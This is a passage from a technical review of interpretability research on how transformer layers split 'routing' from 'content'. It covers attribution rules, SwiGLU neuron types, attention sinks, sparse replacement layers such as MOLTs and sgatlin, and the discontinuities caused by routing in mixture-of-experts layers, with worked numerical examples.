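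Another problem with the half rule is that, when there are more than two factors, the credit depends on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the model first multiplies 2 by 3, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. A SwiGLU neuron, σ(p) · p · u, also has three factors. Applied to it directly, the rule would give u half the credit if σ(p) and p are multiplied first, and a quarter if p and u are.

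You et al. also trained a small image classifier with attention but no softmax, so they could multiply the queries, keys and values in either order. The two orders gave identical outputs, but the half rule's scores for them had a correlation of only 0.79.

One way to test the rules is to compare their scores with the effect of removing each token in turn, as You et al. did. On a set of movie-review sentences, CP-LRP's scores correlated with these effects at 0.52 in BERT, an older language model, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. But removal doesn't provide a correct way to divide a product. Setting any one factor of 2 · 3 · 4 to zero removes all 24, so the three effects add up to 72 rather than 24.

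In a different test, Arras and colleagues used each method to rank words by their influence on a model's choice of a singular or plural verb, then checked how highly the verb's subject ranked. A score of 1 means the subject always ranked first.

| Model | All to value vectors (CP-LRP) | Half to each factor (AttnLRP) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 |
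| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.622 | 0.764 |

The half rule did better on BERT and Llama, and the other rule did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the difference between model families. The two studies favour opposite rules on BERT, although they used different tasks and tests. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how the product is divided, because AttnLRP has to pass the attention weights' half back through the softmax, and You and colleagues attribute much of AttnLRP's error to that step.

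We would expect these results if the rules measure different things. Researchers who report relevance scores should say which rule they used, because the choice can change which words appear to matter.

### Neurons whose branches read the same concept

SwiGLU neurons have a designated gate, but the concept a neuron passes on doesn't always arrive through the up branch. Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, by comparing each neuron's reading vectors with its output vector. They counted two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 and opposed if it was below -0.5.

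| Class | Up vector against output vector | Gate vector against output vector |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Aligned | Aligned or opposed |
| Depletion | Opposed | Aligned or opposed |
| Proportional change | Closer to a right angle | Aligned or opposed |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned | Closer to a right angle |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Closer to a right angle |
| Orthogonal output | Closer to a right angle | Closer to a right angle |

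The table ignores the sign of the gate's similarity because negating both the up vector and the output vector does not change the neuron's behaviour. A positive up activation therefore has meaning only in combination with the output vector.

A conditional enrichment neuron fits the usual labels well. In Gerstner and Schütze's illustration, the gate branch detects whether the model predicts a verb, while the up branch measures how strongly the model already predicts the word "review". If the gate is open, the neuron strengthens the up branch's signal, whether it is for or against "review".

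In a proportional change neuron, the roles are reversed. The gate branch reads "review", which is also what the neuron writes, and the up branch sets the amount and the sign. Gerstner and Schütze found an example in OLMo-7B. The neuron's topic comes in through the gate branch, which detects that "when" is absent from the residual stream, while the up branch responds to words about time. If both conditions hold, the neuron promotes "when".

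In double-checking neurons, neither branch has a distinct role. For example, w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1) are at right angles, but both have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents a concept, both branches detect it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this makes detection more precise. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a strong positive activation throughout the half of the plane where the first coordinate is positive. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), this happens only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive.

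In one such neuron, both branches check whether "well" is a likely next word, and the neuron then promotes it, for example after "Oh". In another, both check that "these" is absent and that words like "today" or "nowadays" are likely, and the neuron then promotes "these", as in "these days". Calling one check the routing and the other the content explains little about what these neurons do. These are only a few examples, though. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last layers of one model, and haven't yet tested their interpretations by removing neurons.

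### Moving a gate from value vectors to attention weights

In attention, the weight is a single number and the content is a vector, so they can't simply be swapped. But a scaling factor can move from one to the other. Wang (2026) proves this in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* for a gate g_j ≥ 0 that multiplies each value vector v_j.

Let A_ij be the attention weights at position i, and let Z_i = Σ_j A_ij g_j, assumed to be above zero. Multiplying and dividing each term by Z_i gives

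Σ_j A_ij g_j v_j = Z_i Σ_j Ã_ij v_j, where Ã_ij = A_ij g_j / Z_i

The new weights Ã_ij are nonnegative and sum to Z_i / Z_i = 1, so they are a valid attention pattern. Gating the value vectors is therefore equivalent to applying the same gate to the attention weights and then rescaling the head's output by Z_i.

For example, suppose a head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two positions, whose gates are 1 and 0.2. Gating the value vectors gives 0.5v₁ + 0.1v₂. Z_i is then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the new attention weights are 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. Multiplying 0.83v₁ + 0.17v₂ by 0.6 gives the same output. We could therefore describe the gate as shrinking the second value vector, or as shifting attention toward the first position and scaling down the head's whole output.

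Wang counts this kind of gate as content-side filtering because its size is computed from the value vector. That is a reasonable convention, but it classifies the gate by what it is computed from. The head's output is the same whether the gate is counted as routing or as content.

Attention sinks show why this matters for reading attention patterns. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Models often learn to put the unwanted weight on the first token and to make that token's value vector small. Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.9 and has a value vector of length 0.05, while another token gets a weight of 0.1 and has a value vector of length 1. Their contributions have lengths 0.045 and 0.1. A researcher who looked only at the weights would conclude that the first token matters nine times as much as the other, when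 it contributes less than half as much.

The effect is milder on average in the models Wang trained. In a model with 350 million parameters, the first position received 11% of all attention, and its value vectors were 0.36 times as long as those at later positions. These figures average over all heads, including those that don't use a sink.

Wang also trained models with other ways for a head to do nothing. One adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which acts like an extra position with a value vector of zero. In the 350-million-parameter model with this option, the empty position received 53% of the attention, the first token's share fell to 0.7%, and the first token's value vector returned to normal length. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has the same option, the empty position receives an average of 34% of the attention in one type of attention layer and 48% in the other. In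 another variant, a learned gate multiplies each value vector. A 124-million-parameter model with this gate still put 7.1% of its attention on the first token and kept that token's value vector at normal length, but closed the gate on it.

All these models can make a head output almost nothing, using an empty position, a short value vector or a closed gate. Someone who examined only the routing or only the content would get very different impressions of the same behaviour.

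### What breaks the symmetry

Defenders of the usual division can reply that real layers do more than multiply two factors. Softmax forces the attention weights to be positive and to add up to 1. A router's top-k choice leaves out most experts, so the model never computes their content. And SiLU applies to only one branch of a gated MLP.

The earlier example neuron, with p = 2 and u = −3, has an activation of silu(2) · (−3) ≈ −5.28. Swapping the branches gives silu(−3) · 2 ≈ −0.28, because the gate branch nearly blocks a large negative input while the up branch lets it through. SwiGLU distinguishes its branches mainly by this difference in how they treat negative inputs. When both inputs are large and positive, the order hardly matters. Inputs of 6 and 5 give about 29.9 in one order and 29.8 in the other, so for a double-checking neuron with two strong positive signals, the labels "gate"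 and "up" are still close to arbitrary.

Trained models also use the two slots differently. Gerstner and Schütze found that about a quarter of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B write in roughly the same direction as one of their reading vectors, or roughly the opposite direction. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, where the matching vector is the up vector. Proportional change neurons, where the matching vector is the gate vector, are much less common. If the branches were interchangeable in practice, the two patterns should be about equally common. This is probably the best evidence for the usual labels in MLPs, since it covers every neuron in the model and the same broad pattern appears in all 12 models.

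To test whether it matters where a gate acts in attention, Wang trained models with a gate applied either to the value vectors or only to the attention weights. The gate depended on the length of each value vector. The version that gates only the weights leaves out the rescaling by Z_i, because the softmax makes the weights add up to 1 again.

| Model size | Gain with the gate on value vectors | Gain with the gate on attention weights | Average gate in the attention version |
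|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0037 | −0.0017 | 0.999 |
| 50 million | 0.0069 | 0.0017 | 0.999 |
| 124 million | 0.0059 | −0.0001 | 0.987 |

The gains are reductions in validation loss compared with a model without a gate. The gate on the attention weights stayed almost fully open and brought no consistent benefit. Wang concludes that models use value gates to remove content, which a gate on the attention weights cannot do because it only moves weight elsewhere. This fits the lemma, since the rescaling is what the attention version lacks. But all the gains are small, and each comes from three training runs.

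Another experiment by Wang shows that the routing and content labels can predict different behaviour. Wang corrupted the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors by adding value vectors from unrelated text. At a moderate dose, this raised the loss by 0.110 in the ordinary 124-million-parameter model, by 0.042 in the model with the length-based gate, and by 0.021 in the model with an empty position to attend to. The empty position worked through the routing, since the model that had it put only 20% of its attention on the positions of these vectors, against 36% in the ordinary model. The gated model put 44% there, so the gate must have worked through the content, by shrinking what the model read. The test used only one training run of each model.

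Models can also reach nearly the same loss while using their gates differently. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, the MemGLU gate is proportional to tanh(p) · sech(p), so it peaks at p ≈ 0.88 and then falls back toward zero. In their 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the total squared size of the neurons' activations. In the MemGLU models, 4% were above 0.88 and accounted for less than 9%.

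Of the three changes that Ge and colleagues tried without retraining, closing the gate above that point in trained SwiGLU models did the most damage.

| Change to the gate above p ≈ 0.88 | Rise in loss, 9 million parameters | Rise in loss, 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hold it constant at about 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Let it decay smoothly | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Set it to zero | 0.40 | 0.96 |

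In the larger models, holding the gate constant did about an eighth as much damage as closing it, and even less in the smaller ones. For strong inputs, whether the gate is open therefore seems to matter more than how far it is open, as expected of a switch. The experiment is limited as evidence about the division because it did not make the same changes to the up branch. It shows that trained models depend on their gate's shape, but not that they depend on it more than on the up branch.

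Further training can also remove the asymmetry. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually lowered β from 1 to 0 in its gate function, p · σ(βp). At β = 0 the function is p/2, so the layer is bilinear and its branches are interchangeable. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its SiLU gates through the same training, and the gap was still shrinking. In small models trained from scratch, SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear version, but the two had almost the same loss after equal training time. A language model can therefore do nearly as well without a designated gate, even though models trained with one come to rely on it.

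## The view that the division has to be built into the model

Researchers who think that ordinary layers mix routing and content can design layers that separate them. Some train a replacement that imitates one layer of an existing model, while others train a new model with a different kind of layer.

A gated MLP already has an algebraic form that separates routing from content, since each SwiGLU neuron is a gate multiplied by a linear map. The map has rank one, so its output always lies along a single direction. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) therefore view gated layers as mixtures of rank-one experts in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. The obstacle is that a SiLU gate is exactly zero only when its input is zero, so almost every neuron contributes something for every token. The routing is then a list of thousands of numbers, each controlling very little content.

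### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Transcoders shorten the list because only a few of their units are active at a time. But each unit always writes the same vector, and its activation determines both whether the unit contributes (routing) and how much (content), as in a ReLU neuron.

In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed a replacement layer that gives each unit a matrix instead of a fixed vector. The team works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and calls the layer a MOLT:

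f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The gate of transform t compares x with a vector e_t, subtracts a threshold b_t and applies an activation function φ. For most transforms the result is zero. When it isn't, V_t maps x to a vector with fewer dimensions, and U_t maps that vector back to the dimension of the stream. The number of dimensions in between limits the rank of U_t V_t, which is the number of independent directions in which the transform can write. A transform can produce very different outputs for two inputs that open its gate equally, whereas a transcoder unit would produce the same output for both.

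Addition shows why this might matter. Anthropic's researchers had found transcoder units that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", where only the last digit of the sum counts. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them. Suppose a model places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 9 then means rotating by 324 degrees. This moves 6 from 216 degrees to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5. Rotation is linear, so one linear transform could add 9 to any digit. Ten such transforms would replace the hundred lookup entries otherwise needed to cover every pair of digits.

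The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists MOLTs under interpretability by design, although a MOLT imitates an already trained layer. Lindsey and colleagues train it like a transcoder, and the penalty on each gate is its activation multiplied by the size of U_t V_t. If the penalty left out the size of U_t V_t, training could halve it without changing the output by halving every gate's activation and doubling every U_t V_t.

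The best results came from mixing transforms of different ranks, which worked better than giving them all the same rank for the same total number of parameters. For every transform of rank 512, there were two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so the transforms of each rank had the same total number of matrix weights.

Lindsey and colleagues then compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With equal numbers of active units, the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation (32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many training steps). Performance also seemed to be levelling off as the transcoders grew, though poor tuning might explain that.

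This comparison favours MOLTs in one respect, because it counts an active transform of rank 512 as one unit, the same as a transcoder unit that writes a single vector. A MOLT with few active transforms can therefore leave a researcher with far more to interpret.

A replacement can also have a low error without responding to changes as the original does, so Lindsey and colleagues compared Jacobians too. If g_t is the activation of gate t and g_t′ its derivative, the Jacobian of a MOLT is

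Σ_t g_t U_t V_t + Σ_t g_t′ (U_t V_t x) e_tᵀ

The first sum is the frozen-routing map, and the second is the effect of x on the gates. In a transcoder, each active unit adds a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian, so 50 active units give a rank of at most 50. In a MOLT, 50 transforms of rank 32 could reach a rank of 1,600 in the first sum alone. In an 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially closer to the original layer's than the transcoders' were at the same number of active units. The match also got worse as the transcoders grew, while it was more stable for the MOLTs. The team hadn't yet run this test on Haiku.

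The researchers could tell fairly easily when a transform is active by looking at the text that activates it. One high-rank transform responds to full stops and another to text in Spanish. To find out what a transform does, they trained sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and measured how strongly each transform connects earlier features to later ones. They found these results harder to interpret, probably because many of the connections are interference between features.

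Tracing transforms through attribution graphs for particular prompts worked better, but some transforms seemed redundant. For example, a "France" transform carried a signal from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The same fact can determine both routing and content, even when they have separate weights.

### The Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues developed a similar replacement at about the same time. Their Mixture of Decoders keeps a dense hidden layer and routes only the step after it:

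out = Σ_n a_n W_nᵀ z

The vector z contains the hidden activations, computed from x much as in the original MLP. Nearly all the routing weights a_n are zero. Each expert is linear in z but not in x, so to get a linear map from x, a researcher has to freeze the activation functions used to compute z as well as the routing weights.

The experts also share most of their parameters. The GPT-2 version has 21,490 experts, and a separate matrix for each would take about 51 billion weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead set W_n = D diag(c_n), where all experts share D and each has its own vector of scaling factors c_n, which takes about 19 million weights in total. If none of the factors is zero, each W_n has the same rank as D, whereas a MOLT limits the rank of its transforms to save parameters.

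With this choice, the formula simplifies to

out = (Σ_n a_n c_n) ⊙ (Dᵀ z)

The layer computes a dense output Dᵀz, and the chosen experts rescale its entries. For example, if Dᵀz is (2, −1) and the combined factors are (0.5, 3), the output is (1, −3). So full rank doesn't give the experts complete freedom. For instance, they can't apply different rotations to the same z, as separate MOLT transforms could to x.

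Oldfield and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. It reproduced the original layers more accurately than transcoders at the same sparsity and was competitive on tests of how well its units detect and steer concepts. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms encourage narrower and more interpretable roles, but they haven't established which design is better.

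### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A replacement layer always leaves some error. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, avoids that by training language models with the new layer from the start. The layer, sgatlin, has a large pool of neurons without activation functions and runs only a few of them for each token:

1. A matrix turns x into a query of 128 numbers.
2. The query produces two lists of scores. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, so 224 scores are enough for a pool of 112 × 112 = 12,544 neurons.
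3. The layer keeps the eight neurons with the highest combined scores. These scores are their gating weights g_i.
4. Each chosen neuron reads one number from x, multiplies it by g_i and writes the result along its output vector.

The output is therefore

out = Σ_i g_i w_out,i (w_in,i · x)

With the gating weights fixed, this is a linear map of rank at most eight. The full layer sums 16 such channels, each with its own pool, so each token passes through a linear map that is built from 128 neurons and fully determined by the gating weights.

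Schug applies no activation function to the gating weights either. For a selected neuron, both g_i and w_in,i · x are linear in x, as in Shazeer's bilinear layer, where the branches are interchangeable. In sgatlin, g_i is the gate because it also determines whether the neuron runs.

Schug compared sgatlin with an ordinary MLP, a SwiGLU layer and two kinds of expert layer, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Sgatlin's perplexity was competitive at all four computing budgets tested, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. But models trained with the same number of operations can take different times to train, because current chips work best on dense computations.

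The linear neurons were important for performance. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, sgatlin reached a perplexity of 18.19. Adding an activation function to the neurons raised it to 20.64 with Swish, 20.84 with GELU and 21.09 with ReLU. Choosing which neurons to run seems to provide enough nonlinearity for this design, so making the content linear doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

To see whether the gating weights are interpretable, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Similar words often had similar gating weights, with clusters for names, pronouns and punctuation. Schug also took a new sentence about a dog called Max and searched other stories for the words with the most similar gating weights. The matches for "dog" included "bunny", "kitten" and "cat". For "wore", even the nearest matches were distant and had no apparent connection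 in meaning.

Schug then used patching to test whether the gating weights affect what the model recalls. The prompts came from pairs such as "The turtle was slow". While the model processed one noun, Schug replaced its gating weights with those from a prompt about another noun, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the second noun's adjective:

effect = (m_patched − m_original) / (m_other − m_original)

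Here m is the score of the first adjective minus the score of the second. If m is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the other prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is 0.25. The effects were moderate, and larger at the noun than at the last token before the answer. Patching all four layers had much more effect than patching any single one. The routing therefore carries some of the stored associations, but the test doesn't measure how much the content carries.

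### Value vectors with readable entries

MOLTs and sgatlin change the MLP and make its content linear. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changes attention, and gives up linear content to make it more readable. Oskin considers attention patterns legible already, because anyone can plot them, and leaves them as they are. The simplest version just passes each value vector through a sigmoid:

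out_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O σ(W_V x_j)

Each entry of the value vector now lies between 0 and 1, and Oskin interprets it as the degree to which some feature is present at position j. But the sigmoid between W_V and W_O means they no longer multiply into a single matrix, so the head is nonlinear even with the attention weights frozen, and the usual expansion into virtual attention heads no longer works.

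| Design | Routing | Content | Linear in x once the routing is frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOLT | φ(e_t · x − b_t) | U_t V_t x | Yes |
| Mixture of Decoders | a_n | W_nᵀ z | Only if the nonlinearity in z is frozen too |
| sgatlin | g_i | w_out,i (w_in,i · x) | Yes |
| Head with bounded value vectors | A_ij | W_O σ(W_V x_j) | No |

Oskin first tried to constrain what a head writes by tying its output to the vocabulary. This failed because the heads settled on a constant output that reflected how common each word is. The successful designs leave W_O unconstrained and apply two training penalties to the entries of the value vectors. One favours entries near 0, so that each feature is usually absent. The other favours entries near either 0 or 1, so that each feature is clearly present or absent.

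An entry counts as selective if it varies between tokens and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half the time. In models with 125 million parameters, 44–62% of entries were selective, except in some versions where the combined penalties switched off too many entries. About half of the selective entries had a clear meaning. One responded to words such as "body", "mind" and "love", and another to "businesses" and "taxes".

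Most versions performed about as well as an ordinary model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, the ordinary model scored 0.254 and most of the others between 0.22 and 0.27. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives MLP units a similar form, which makes the model slightly worse at grammar. When Oskin combined the two designs, the share of selective entries in attention fell to 30–35%, and most entries in the shallow layers became constant. After a second pass through the training data, the ordinary model scored 0.275 on LAMBADA, and two of the combined models scored about 0.26.

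### Whether the imposed split describes the original model

A replacement can reproduce a layer's outputs and still compute them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using one ReLU neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same pairs of neurons. But when Olah made a single input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear 5% of the time, the transcoder added a unit that recognises this input and writes out the answer directly. This reduces the number of active units, but the original layer has no special unit for that input.

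The difference can be seen in the Jacobian. In the original layer, each output depends only on the matching input, while the extra unit makes the first three outputs depend on one another's inputs. In Olah's experiment, adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians removed the extra unit. This makes the MOLT results encouraging, but they don't show that MOLTs find the original mechanism. Olah doesn't think a perfect match is desirable in real models, because neurons shared between features create small effects that a simple explanation should leave out.

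Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence that the problem affects real transcoders. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's was only about 0.3, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The units that copy single neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the rest reached only about 0.05 on their own. Most of these other units did not reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start.

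Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, whose periodic responses are consistent with representing numbers on a circle. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the transcoder units that matter most for addition are copies of those neurons. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The geometric structure that motivated MOLTs may well be real, but ordinary neurons seem able to represent it without a new kind of unit.

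Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons of the original MLP and added a small trained correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Researchers who want a short list of active units may therefore not need to replace the neurons. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test MOLTs, and their corrected neurons were worse than transcoders at picking out specific two-word phrases.

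New architectures avoid the problem of imitation, since an sgatlin layer's linear map is the model's own computation. But interpreting such a model doesn't explain the SwiGLU models already in use, so the design's advocates have to hope that developers adopt it. Schug's performance results make adoption more plausible, but the interpretability experiments used only a tiny model trained on children's stories.

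### Whether the content becomes readable

A linear map can be hard to understand, even though it is easier to analyse than a nonlinear one. A map of rank 512 can combine hundreds of input directions and write in hundreds of output directions. A researcher can calculate all of these directions and still have no short description of what the map does. Sgatlin's maps have lower rank, but they change from token to token, so Schug mostly interprets them by comparing their gating weights. This gives more information about when a map is used than about what it does.

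Simple, bounded units can also be hard to interpret. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, traces one cause to the penalty that pushes each entry v towards 0 or 1. If μ is the entry's average, the average penalty is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − var(v)

The penalty is zero for an entry that is always 0, which carries no information, and also for one that is 0 for half the tokens and 1 for the other half, which may be a useful detector. When Oskin applied this penalty to a fully rebuilt model, only 2% of the readings inside the MLPs stayed selective. A second penalty on entries that barely vary raised this to 25%, and letting each unit learn how far to use an ordinary activation function raised it to 78%.

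Even then, Oskin could match the output to a recognisable category of words for only 38.7% of the MLP readings. In attention, half the entries were selective, but only 18 of the 72 heads in the deeper layers were clearly readable. Oskin concludes that detecting something cleanly and having a nameable effect are different properties. The 78% figure is also unstable. Many entries vary only slightly more than the test requires, so the share of selective entries can change by tens of percentage points between training checkpoints.

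### What remains to be explained about the gates

Building a split into the model doesn't explain why a particular gate opens. This is easiest to explain in a MOLT, where each gate compares one linear function of x with a threshold. Ordinary routers also compute linear functions of their input, and *RouterInterp* (2026) uses this to describe their weights as combinations of sparse-autoencoder features. This description doesn't explain how earlier layers produced those features.

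In sgatlin, a neuron runs only if its score is higher than its competitors', so its weights alone aren't enough to predict when it will be active. Neurons that share an entry in one of the two score lists also tend to be active together. Some similarities between gating weights may therefore come from this shortcut for searching the pool rather than from what the neurons do. The clusters of names and punctuation show that the gating weights also reflect the text, but Schug didn't separate the two influences.

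Oskin's heads keep their ordinary queries and keys, so their attention patterns are no easier to explain than those of other heads.

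## Whether the three kinds of routing are alike

Attention heads, gated MLPs and expert layers share one form, but a method that works on one may not work on the others. Whether it does depends on several properties that the shared form leaves out.

| | Attention head | Gated MLP | Expert layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the routing selects | Positions in the text | Neurons | Whole MLPs |
| Do the options compete? | Yes, the weights add up to 1 | No | Yes, only the top k run, and their weights usually add up to 1 |
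| Range of a routing weight | Between 0 and 1 | From about −0.28 upwards, with no limit | 0 for unchosen experts, usually up to 1 for chosen ones |
| Response to a small change in the input | Smooth | Smooth | Smooth until the choice of experts changes, then a jump |
| Content | Linear in the vector at the selected position | Linear in x | Nonlinear in x |
| Linear once the routing is frozen? | Yes | Yes | No |

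Positions compete for attention, so each position's weight depends on the other positions' scores. If a head gives two positions weights of 0.5 each and the first position's score rises by ln 3 (about 1.1), the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, even though the second position's score stayed the same. A gate activation depends only on its own neuron's weights and on x, so opening one gate doesn't change the others.

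A gated MLP and an expert layer compute both the routing and the content from the same vector x. In attention, the routing depends on the vectors at two positions and the content on only one of them, so a head can send the same content to different positions with different weights.

### Competition between experts

A router determines which experts run and how much weight each one gets. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), the weights can come from a softmax over some or all of the experts. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, and the router picks the two with the highest scores. A softmax over those two scores gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the third expert's score rises to 1.1, the second expert's weight drops from 0.27 to 0, and the third's jumps from 0 to 0.29.

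Qwen3-30B-A3B applies the softmax to all its experts' scores and then rescales the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1. In exact arithmetic, this rescaling cancels the effect of the unchosen experts' scores, because they change every chosen weight by the same factor. An unchosen expert's score therefore affects the result only if it rises enough to change which experts are chosen. This contradicts the suggestion in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) that the unchosen experts' scores still influence the result.

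When the second and third experts tie in this example, the layer's output jumps by 0.27 times the difference between their outputs, which can be large even though their scores are equal. A ReLU neuron also switches on and off, but it switches exactly where its signal is zero, so the output doesn't jump.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes top-k selection as a map that is constant within regions with flat boundaries. Its remedy for the discontinuities is to run a few extra experts near ties and smooth the weights only there. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces top-k selection with a ReLU, so that an expert's weight shrinks to zero before the expert switches off. It also drops the softmax, which makes the router much more like an MLP gate. Any number of experts can be active at once, and their weights have no upper limit.

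Designs can also cross over in the other direction. Zhong and colleagues argue that, in principle, any design for attention could work in an MLP and vice versa. One of their examples is MoBA, a form of attention that divides the text into blocks and lets each query read only the top-scoring blocks. MoBA scores a block by comparing the query with the average of the block's keys. It needs the keys because they come from the current text, whereas an MLP's experts keep the same weights for every input.

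### Freezing a router and the gates behind it

Holding the router's weights at the values they took on one input, x₀, doesn't make an expert layer linear:

out = Σ_e g_e(x₀) W_down^e ( silu(W_gate^e x) ⊙ W_up^e x )

The superscript e marks each expert's own matrices. Every expert still multiplies two functions of x, so the freeze has to be nested. A researcher must fix which experts run, their weights, and the gates inside each of them:

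out = Σ_e g_e(x₀) W_down^e diag( silu(W_gate^e x₀) ) W_up^e x

For example, suppose a router picks experts A and B, which have one neuron each. To keep the numbers simple, their gates use ReLU:

A(x) = relu(x₁) · x₂

B(x) = relu(x₂) · (x₁ + 2x₂)

Suppose also that A's router score exceeds B's by x₂ ln 3. At x = (2, 1), A gets a weight of 0.75 and B gets 0.25. The experts output 2 and 4, so the layer outputs 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. At x = (4, 2), the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the experts output 8 and 16, so the layer outputs 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 16 = 8.8. A linear map that gives 2.5 at (2, 1) must give 5 at (4, 2).

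| Frozen at its values for (2, 1) | Output at (2, 1) | Output at (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Choice of experts | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Choice and router weights | 2.5 | 10 |
| Choice and the experts' gates | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Choice, router weights and gates | 2.5 | 5 |

Only the last row passes. The fully frozen layer computes 0.25x₁ + 2x₂. Freezing only the choice of experts has no effect here because both inputs go to experts A and B, but it would have an effect if the second input went to a different expert.

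Some methods need only part of this freeze. Integrated Gradients, for example, explains an output by adding up derivatives along a straight path from an all-zero input to the real one. Its scores for the input tokens should add up to the total change in the output, but derivatives miss jumps. If the output rises smoothly by 6 along the path and jumps by 4 where the choice of experts changes, then however small the steps are, the scores add up to 6 rather than 10.

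*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured this mismatch on 60 questions in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. One version of the test recomputed the choice of experts at every step of the path. The other kept the experts chosen for the real input but let the router weights vary.

| Steps along the path | Median mismatch, new choice at each step | Median mismatch, frozen choice |
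|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing the choice of experts reduced the mismatch on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200 steps. This is good evidence that the discrete choice causes most of the problem in this model, though some mismatch remained. Freezing also slightly changes the function being explained, because experts run on intermediate inputs that the router might have sent to other experts.

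The scores can still be useful when the mismatch is large. In Nguyen's tests on the same model, removing tokens in order of their scores worked better than removing them in random order for 91% of the outputs, and the size of the mismatch was a poor predictor of how well the ranking did.

### Comparing inputs that go to different experts

Researchers often want to know whether a difference between two inputs comes from the gate or from the up branch. Vicidomini answers this for an ordinary gated MLP by applying the symmetric identity for products to every neuron. Let w_n be how strongly neuron n writes in some output direction, g_n its gate activation and u_n its up activation. For a true and a false sentence, the difference in the layer's output along that direction is

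Σ_n w_n ū_n Δg_n + Σ_n w_n ḡ_n Δu_n

The first sum is the gate's part and the second is the up branch's, with the averages and differences taken over the two sentences.

This works because neuron n is the same neuron in both cases. In an expert layer, each expert has its own gates and up branches. If the true sentence goes to expert 1 and the false sentence to expert 2, Δg_n is the difference between the activations of two unrelated neurons. Vicidomini concludes that the split has no layer-level counterpart in an expert layer.

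A small example shows that this is more than notation. Suppose each expert has two neurons, every w_n is 1, and both router weights are 1.

| | Gate activations | Up activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, true sentence | 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 5 |
| Expert 2, false sentence | 2 and 0 | 1 and 4 | 2 |

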